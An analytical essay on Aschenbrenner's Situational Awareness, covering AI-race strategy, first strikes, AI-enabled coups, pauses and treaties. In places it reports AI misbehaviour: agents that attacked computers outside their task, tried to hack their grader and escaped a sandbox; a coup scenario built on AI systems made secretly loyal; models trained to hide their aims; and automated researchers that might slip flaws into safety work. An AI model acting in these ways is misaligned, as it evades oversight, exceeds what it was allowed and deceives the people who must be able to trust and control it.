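*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a country with a large technological lead could carry out a disarming strike but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, points out that AI could also help the defender deceive such a system.

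Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs near-certainty of disarming its enemy. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, because losing 20 cities is far worse than losing two. On this view, even an imperfect ability to disarm China could make American threats more credible. Aschenbrenner's claim might then hold in a weaker form, in which the leader gains bargaining power but not "complete dominance".

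Economic superiority, too, has limited value as long as retaliation remains possible. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they have had little success in forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also lists weakening a rival in small steps, none of which would be worth a nuclear war, as a way a leader might avoid retaliation.

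### Whether months could be enough

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is very fast. The first superintelligences might hack an enemy's forces, direct small drone swarms against its leaders or design new biological weapons. These methods would require much less production than a new army. But against a nuclear power, they would have to prevent retaliation and work the first time, without a full test.

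Winter-Levy considers a sudden advantage more plausible if it comes from using AI to learn much more from intelligence a country already collects, because its rivals might not notice. They would notice a large missile defence system or an ocean full of sensors, and would have time to respond. Hidden progress in intelligence could therefore leave a rival's weapons unusually vulnerable for months, though the attacker would still have to destroy them all.

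Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient AI lead. A two-year lead reaches only the lower end of that range, and a seven-month lead falls well short. Superintelligence, which the estimate does not assume, could shorten the preparation. Even so, a lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear power unless hacking alone can prevent retaliation.

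### The incentive to strike first

If a short lead were expected to bring total superiority, the follower would have a strong reason to attack before the leader could use it. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, especially against the data centres that run a rival's superintelligence, before that system can produce drone swarms or an impenetrable missile defence.

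Pruet and colleagues compare a world where AI's benefits arrive gradually with one where they arrive abruptly. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose the follower rates complete domination by its rival as a loss of 100, and the war that would follow an attack on the rival's data centres as a loss of 30. Suppose also that the attack has a 50% chance of preventing domination.

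| Chance of domination if the follower waits | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 30 + 45 = 75 |

In this example, the follower does better by attacking once it puts the chance of domination above 60%. If the attack might lead to nuclear war, the follower would have to be much more certain of losing for attacking to be the better choice. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of such sabotage to deter any country from seeking AI dominance.

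The calculation creates a difficulty for Aschenbrenner's advice, because the more convincingly the United States argues that its lead will be decisive, the more reason China has to act early. He hopes to avoid a last attempt at sabotage by offering China a deal once the outcome is clear, but China might strike before then. He also notes that many forecasts put AGI around 2027, and that some observers expect China to be ready by that year to invade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

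Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous long before one is possible. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes RAND workshops whose participants considered AI's ability to track enemy missiles. The resulting report warned that even a modest improvement in tracking could make a country feel much less secure in a crisis. It might build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Each step makes a disarming strike harder but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

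*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a more recent RAND publication, therefore puts avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. It recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Resilience would also weaken the case for striking first. In the example above, if the attack had only a 25% chance of preventing domination, the follower would do better to wait even if it were certain to lose the race.

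## Why it matters who leads: dictatorship, power at home and the race itself

Even a lead too small to bring military dominance could matter a great deal if the leader used superintelligence to make its rule permanent. Aschenbrenner's main moral argument for an American victory is that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end.

### A dictatorship that could not fall

Dictators have always depended on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd and officers who could plot a coup, and even the most secure ruler eventually dies. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove almost all threats to a dictator's rule. Perfectly obedient robots would replace soldiers and police officers, and AI systems loyal to the ruler would check every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. Even the ruler's death might not end such a regime. Forethought's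 *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize power with AI, suggests that the group could use AI systems to pursue its goals far into the future.

Small yearly risks add up, so reducing them makes a large difference. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has only a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut that yearly risk a hundredfold, to 0.02%, the regime's chance of lasting a century would be 98%.

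Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so his argument does not depend on American values being better. Free debate, experiment and competition let a society notice its mistakes and change course, while a permanent dictatorship would preserve the ruling party's mistakes. People who dislike American values can accept this reasoning, but it counts equally against an American government that made itself permanent. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it, and hopes that the United States would let very different values flourish.

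He also admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. He worries because of its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and mass surveillance. His argument does not require certainty about the Party's plans, because even a moderate chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be a strong reason to prevent a Chinese victory.

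An American victory would do less for people in China. Aschenbrenner wants to offer Beijing a deal that would guarantee noninterference in its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The Party could still use AI to entrench itself at home, unless the deal also restricted surveillance and robotic policing.

### Power in the leading democracy

The same technology could threaten democracy in the United States. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

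Replacing soldiers with robots could remove this protection. The military might program the robots to obey even illegal orders from the head of state. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might take control of them. Or the robots might be secretly loyal to a person outside the chain of command, such as the head of the project that developed their AI.

Forethought describes how such a secret loyalty could spread. In one scenario, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make all future systems secretly loyal to him, so each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect it, so the military deploys the compromised systems, and the director eventually uses them to surround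 the White House.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them. In its April 2025 report, Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to detect. It expects detection to become harder if the people who insert a hidden loyalty have much better AI than the people looking for it.

Aschenbrenner thinks leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse than a government project. In Situational Awareness he writes that a chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need the employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. He would rather rely on the constitution, the courts and other institutions that have limited the government's power for hundreds of years. He points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private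 companies nuclear weapons. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and that allied countries should take part as a further check.

Situational Awareness relies on generals refusing illegal orders as one safeguard, but it also argues that a dictator's robots would not refuse. American institutions built their record while the government needed many people to carry out its orders, so that record is weak evidence of how they would cope once the government no longer needed those people.

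A single project would make the problem harder. If no other developer matched it, nobody else could reliably check its models, and the government and military would depend on one supplier. Forethought thinks centralisation could put the project many years ahead of other developers. The wide lead Aschenbrenner wants over China could therefore also be a lead over every other institution in the United States.

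Centralisation also has advantages, since it could improve security and stop American companies from racing each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether these outweigh the drawbacks, but tentatively concludes that they don't, because centralisation would concentrate power.

This example uses invented numbers to show the trade-off, including an 80% chance that a Chinese victory would lead to a permanent dictatorship.

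| Arrangement | Chance that the United States wins | Chance of dictatorship if it wins | Overall chance of dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing labs | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| One project, good safeguards | 90% | 10% | 17% |
| One project, poor safeguards | 90% | 20% | 26% |

On these numbers, a single project reduces the overall risk only if it keeps the risk at home below about 13%. If it raised the chance of an American victory to only 85%, the limit would be about 9%.

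Aschenbrenner's case for a government project therefore depends on good safeguards. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent developers, ensuring that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup, and letting outside auditors look for secret loyalties. It also recommends oversight by courts and legislators. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked. Aschenbrenner admitted in 2024 that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would function.

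A fast intelligence explosion would leave little time to add them later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI might then be able to decide for itself whether to share power.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics object that Aschenbrenner helps to bring about the race he describes. They draw on securitisation theory, from international relations. An issue becomes securitised when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Measures that would normally be unacceptable then seem justified, as lockdowns did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

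In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined attempts to persuade governments that something threatened all of humanity, such as nuclear weapons, climate change or the hole in the ozone layer. The attempts tended to fail when the great powers saw the issue mainly as one of national security. For example, plans for international control of atomic energy failed in the 1940s because governments feared losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons.

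Aschenbrenner calls his forecast of a government project descriptive, but his readers include people who could help start one. The critics also doubt that a government that saw AI as a fight for national survival would slow down once it was ahead. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. If the critics are right, the United States might gain a healthy lead and then be unwilling to give up any of it for safety.

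Sears's cases do not prove that the language caused the failures. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals anyway, which could explain both why they talked about national security and why they failed to cooperate. The ozone hole was also an easier problem, because no country could gain a military advantage by making it worse.

Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to recognise AI's importance whatever Americans say. He argues that AI will start to automate software engineering and companies worth $10 trillion will build enormous clusters, and that no government could overlook these developments. A Chinese government plan had already set the goal in 2017 of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

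But it also matters when Beijing decides to make an all-out effort. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, a rival that starts a year later has much less time to build data centres and train researchers. Alerting China early is therefore riskier if AGI arrives soon, as Aschenbrenner expects, than if it arrives later.

The essays might alert the rival they warn about. Aschenbrenner has acknowledged this risk and said he hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read them. Chinese readers have found them, and in August 2026 a column about risks to human survival on the Chinese site Sina Finance summarised the series' forecasts.

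But the essays could influence Chinese leaders who never read them. If the US government treated AI mainly as a military technology, the Chinese government might copy its approach. The opposite may have happened with genetic engineering. Some Western enthusiasts predicted that China would use it to produce more intelligent children, but Western governments did not treat it as a security issue, and neither did China. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison.

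There is some support for the idea that American policy has spurred China on. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that attempts to contain China have strengthened its drive for advanced technology. But this is an opinion article, and it is more about what the United States did than how Americans described AI. China also wanted technological self-sufficiency before the chip controls began, so it is hard to know what it would have done otherwise.

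### Whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence

Chinese policy documents increasingly mention AGI, but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian thinks it was safe to read the term as general-purpose AI in 2017 but no longer is. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore pathways" towards AGI and mentions general-purpose large models separately.

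The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that Beijing takes AGI very seriously. It cites a meeting at the industry ministry in June 2025 and the "AI+" plan that followed in August, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Under what Beijing calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres and funds research, while companies turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

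Other analysts think the Chinese government cares more about using AI throughout the economy than about racing to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a two-sided race to AGI powerful but misleading. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as focused on widespread use that the state can monitor and steer. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced that it is near and decisive.

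These accounts partly disagree about what counts as racing. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate, the character who believes in the race argues that China's leaders have been committed to AI for at least a decade. That is plausible, but a government can spend heavily on factory robots and medical software without trying to build superintelligence.

The spending figures also suggest different goals in China and the United States. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites announced Chinese infrastructure investments of about $250 billion, adjusted for lower prices in China, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence programme. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend almost three times as much in 2026 alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and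 robotics, with Alibaba and DeepSeek among the exceptions.

Many leading Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how to reach AGI. They expect AI to need a body, or at least extensive contact with the physical world, to learn as people do. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a similar view, briefed the Politburo at a study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Qian thinks the chip shortage makes this approach attractive because it relies on China's strength in manufacturing. This approach would probably take much longer than a software-based intelligence explosion.

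Chinese companies may nevertheless be moving towards automated AI research without describing it that way. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, said in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. A company can automate research just to save money, so the lack of official talk about superintelligence is only limited reassurance.

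By late 2026 the talk was also becoming more open. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on self-improving AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Even so, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

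At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi promoted open-source technology and presented China as the champion of a new global AI order (AsiaOne, *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, 2026). Promoting open-source technology would be odd for a government that expected a secret lead to decide who holds power, but it makes sense for one that is behind. On 16 November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest warning of its kind in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers doubt that it signals a change of policy.

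On balance, Beijing wants to lead in AI but does not seem to have started a crash programme for superintelligence. It could be hiding one, but a project on the scale Aschenbrenner imagines would need far more advanced chips than China appears to have. His forecast depended on China recognising AGI's importance, so it may still come true. But he expected rapid advances in AI and huge American investments to bring about that recognition, and both have happened. His case for assuming an all-out Chinese effort weakens the longer Beijing holds back.

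### How far American policy has followed

The framing has had more success in American rhetoric than in policy. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the Biden administration later issued a rule limiting worldwide access to American AI technology. The Wire China found the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI in 2025 and more interested in keeping American technology dominant globally. The administration still described competition with China as a race that only one side could win.

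AI companies have used similar language. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Such warnings may be sincere, but they also help companies that want government support or less regulation.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) criticises the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. It argues that AI has no clear finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. Aschenbrenner could reply that during an intelligence explosion, four years would be more than enough to gain a decisive advantage.

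In September 2026 President Trump began saying "super intelligence" instead of "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). But the leading American labs remain separate private companies, and the administration has at times been willing to sell China advanced chips. Neither is what one would expect from a government that believes the next few years will decide the fate of democracy.

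Much of the rhetoric may owe little to Aschenbrenner, since many people in Washington saw technology as a contest with China before he published the essays. Trump has also not adopted the whole argument. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

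## Spending a lead on safety, and the alternative of agreement

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead for a pause of perhaps six months or for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Both take time, so only a leader with time to spare can do either.

### What a pause costs

The table uses the earlier model, in which each country gains five OOMs in the year after it automates AI research. The leader stops for six months halfway through that year, while the follower continues.

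| Lead before the pause | Lead after the pause | Gap when the leader resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 3.5 OOMs ahead |
| 7 months | 1 month | 0.4 OOM ahead |
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 1.7 OOMs behind |

A developer with a two-year lead is still far ahead after a six-month pause. A lead of seven months, towards the upper end of the estimates for 2026, shrinks to one month, which a small delay in restarting would use up. If the lead is only two months, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause.

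Moving computing power to alignment research can use up less of a lead than stopping. If the leader moves half its computing power for a year and progress slows in proportion, the leader loses six months. If progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, the leader loses three and a half months, so a leader seven months ahead would keep half its lead.

Security may also use up part of the lead. Aschenbrenner warns that a lab could reach the brink of superintelligence before it can protect the model weights. It would then have to press ahead and risk theft, or wait until its defences were ready. If it waited six months, on top of a six-month pause for safety, a two-year lead would shrink to one year. A pause also makes theft more damaging, because the leader's best model does not improve during it, so a thief who copies the model at any point in the pause catches up.

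The leader may want to keep some of its lead for military reasons too. If the United States insisted on staying a year ahead, a two-year lead would leave 12 months for safety and security together, and a seven-month lead would leave none.

### Whether the leader would stop

To decide how long it can pause, the leader has to know how far behind the follower is. Suppose the US government thinks its lead is between four and ten months. If it refuses to risk falling behind, it can pause for at most four months, even if its lead is actually ten. Better intelligence about Chinese labs could therefore give it more time for safety research.

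The leader also has to notice the danger in time. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggests there may be some warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could hijack computers across the whole internet.

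How long a warning lasts depends on the speed of progress. If a lab sees the first clear failure half an OOM before AI becomes dangerous, it has six months to respond at one OOM a year, but about five weeks at five OOMs a year. A more capable system might also hide its aims, and then the lab might get no warning.

Even a leader that knows it should stop may prefer to use its lead for something else. A president who expects each month of progress to bring almost a year of new military technology would give up a lot by waiting. Aschenbrenner explains well why a two-month lead would rule out caution, but a two-year lead would allow caution without ensuring it. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy".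 Two months later he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi. Views that change this quickly make it hard to predict what an American government would do with a long lead.

### Binding the American labs

Several competing companies hold the American lead. Suppose one lab is seven months ahead of China and its closest American rival is six months ahead. If the first lab pauses for six months and its rival doesn't, the American lead shrinks by only one month, and the first lab ends up five months behind its rival. Dangerous AI would arrive almost as soon as it would have without the pause.

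Employees of the leading labs raised this problem in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, warned that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, their companies also endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

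On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress now and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety.

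The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind reacted favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

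The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order. The Associated Press notes that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the threat of triple damages gives the companies a reason to avoid firm commitments to each other. A government-mandated slowdown would be legally safer, but Trump had rejected that kind of regulation.

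The US government can already impose some limits. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). But these limits applied to finished models. To slow an intelligence explosion, the government would also have to control how labs use AI in their own research, which is much harder for outsiders to see.

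Labs sometimes stop voluntarily when something goes wrong. Fortune reported that OpenAI said in late September it was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a "sandbox", an isolated test environment. It is easier for a lab to stop after a specific failure than to hold back for months because of a danger its competitors may not recognise.

Aschenbrenner's national project would largely solve the problem by merging the leading labs, but it would also concentrate power at home.

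### Whether six months would be enough

Aschenbrenner gives six months as an example, without estimating how long the safety work would take. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A one-year pause would use up half of a two-year lead, and a two-year pause would use up all of it. A seven-month lead is too short for either. But Amodei wants companies, and eventually countries, to slow down together, so not all of the extra time would have to come out of the American lead.

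Six months could allow much more alignment research during an intelligence explosion than it would today. Automated researchers could do five years of ordinary work in that time if they made alignment research ten times faster, but only one year's worth if they doubled its speed. Alignment research may benefit less than coding, because its results are harder to check. The automated researchers would also be the systems whose trustworthiness was in doubt, and one with aims of its own might produce safety work with flaws that people miss.

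Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter. Researchers can learn far more from today's models about how AI goes wrong. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea of saving the lead for the middle of the intelligence explosion. But the later a pause comes, the more progress each month of it gives up. A six-month pause gives up half an OOM of progress at today's trend rate and 2.5 OOMs at the speed Aschenbrenner expects during the explosion.

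The plan also assumes that people can keep control of the leader's system. If they can't, it doesn't matter much which country built it, because neither would hold the power that Aschenbrenner wants to keep from China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but still treats leadership in AI as national power. Aschenbrenner avoids the contradiction by assuming that control is a solvable problem, but solving it could take longer than the lead lasts.

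The risk of losing control can justify giving up some of the chance of winning. Suppose that, by racing, the United States has a 90% chance of building superintelligence first, but then a 40% chance of losing control of it. The chance of a superintelligence under American control is 54% (0.9 × 0.6). If slowing down reduces the risk of losing control to 20%, slowing down is worthwhile as long as the chance of finishing first stays above 67.5%. This calculation treats a Chinese victory as being as bad as losing control. Anyone who thinks losing control is worse should accept a greater risk of losing the race.

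### The case against treaties

If both countries slowed down together, the one ahead could work on safety without spending its lead. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also understand how much power it could gain by building it first. He adds that climate treaties have achieved little, even though he thinks climate change is a much easier problem.

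His main objection is that "breakout" would be too easy. A country could sign the treaty, secretly restart its research and reach superintelligence before the others could respond. Each side would fear that the other was about to do this, which would give it another reason to cheat first.

Aschenbrenner expects an AI treaty to be unstable, like complete nuclear disarmament, because a small violation could bring an overwhelming advantage. If neither side has nuclear weapons and one secretly builds 100 warheads, it gains a monopoly. He considers the American and Soviet agreements of the 1980s more stable because they greatly reduced the number of nuclear weapons but left each side with thousands. When both sides have 5,000 warheads, another 100 hardly change the balance, since each side can still destroy the other. Rapid technological change can also make arms control unstable, and he cites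 the Washington Naval Treaty and other arms limits after the First World War.

How much a cheater gains depends on when the agreement starts and how quickly others notice the violation.

| When both countries stop | Cheater's speed | Gap if others notice after two months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automating AI research | 1 OOM a year | 0.2 OOM (1.5×) | 0.5 OOM (3×) |
| After automating AI research | 5 OOMs a year | 0.8 OOM (7×) | 2.5 OOMs (300×) |

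An agreement would be much more stable if both countries stopped before they automated AI research. Even after that point, a country caught cheating after two months would be only about two months ahead if the other could resume at the same speed. That lead would probably not be decisive against a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner's case for American leadership works if a lead of a year or two decides the outcome, but his case against treaties needs the stronger claim that a lead of a few months is enough.

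### Verification

The equipment for training large models is fairly hard to hide. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and analysts have used satellite images to estimate how many chips are at Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could also count chips at the factories and track where they go.

But satellites can't show what the chips are doing. A site training a forbidden model may look the same as one serving customers. A treaty would probably need inspectors inside the data centres, or equipment that records how the chips are used.

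Better algorithms would gradually undermine a limit on chips. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOM a year, a cluster of 10,000 chips could do after two years what initially took 100,000. The smaller cluster would need about 10 MW, so it would be much easier to hide than one that needs 100 MW. The treaty would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, or restrict the research itself.

Inspections also conflict with secrecy. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying that companies keep their promises, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. A Chinese inspector with that kind of access to an American lab could learn the algorithmic secrets Aschenbrenner wants to protect. Inspectors who measured only how much computing power a lab used would learn less, but might miss violations that used few chips.

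Fear of losing control of AI could make governments less tempted to cheat on a treaty. Aschenbrenner assumes that a country that cheats gains a decisive advantage, but it would gain nothing if it lost control of the AI it built. A government that thought a rushed programme would probably end in loss of control would have a reason to comply even if nobody could catch it cheating. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some in the Chinese leadership take this danger seriously, though not necessarily enough to give up a chance of winning.

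### The talks in 2026

The United States and China have started to discuss these risks. Negotiators talked about AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for AI incidents, and improve crisis communication between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered these steps important.

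The United States and China use different names for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

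The September agreement covers exchanges of views and reports of incidents, and does not limit what either country may build. But it could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had chosen, Washington could use the agreement to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident.

China's reaction to Amodei's proposal shows how difficult a stronger agreement would be. Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". One Chinese commentator objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. But less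 than two weeks later Beijing agreed to the dialogue, so it had not rejected all cooperation.

Export controls slow China down, so the United States can pause with less risk to its lead. They also make China less willing to join a pause. A government that wanted an agreement might have to give up some of the advantage that allowed it to pause alone.

### The offer after victory

Once victory was clear, Aschenbrenner would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting nonproliferation and safety rules. He expects China to agree because it will know that it has lost. Chinese leaders might well prefer secure rule at home, along with new medicines and technologies, to a hopeless contest.

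Aschenbrenner models his proposed deal on nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. He calls this the only approach "that's been shown to work". But the Soviet Union and China kept their nuclear weapons, whereas his deal would require China to accept lasting inferiority in a technology that he says could make those weapons useless.

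China would also have to trust the American promise. American power would keep growing after the deal, and a later president could break it with few consequences. In the earlier example of a first strike, China's loss was 100 from American domination and 30 from war. If defeat is otherwise certain, an attack with a 50% chance of preventing it has an expected loss of 80. If the deal means a loss of 20 for China when the United States keeps its word and 100 when it doesn't, China should accept unless it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 75%. If the attack has an 80% chance of success, its expected loss falls to 50, and China should refuse the deal if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 38%.

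The United States could make its promise more credible by leaving China a secure nuclear deterrent or a share of control over the most powerful AI systems. Either would reduce the dominance that was supposed to get China to negotiate.

Timing an offer to China would also be difficult. Strict secrecy would make it harder for Beijing to see how far behind it was, and a demonstration of American strength might convince it that it had to act immediately. Given the incentive to strike first, China might resort to sabotage before Washington considered victory clear enough to make the offer.

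A safety pause would make this worse, because it would give China hope of catching up and more time for sabotage. After a six-month pause, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, and the United States could perhaps still make a convincing offer. A seven-month lead would shrink to one month, and China would have little reason to concede.

Negotiating earlier has the advantage that both countries still have something to lose and something to trade. For example, Washington could relax some chip controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. But Beijing has recently been turning away Nvidia chips, so it might not give up much to get more of them.
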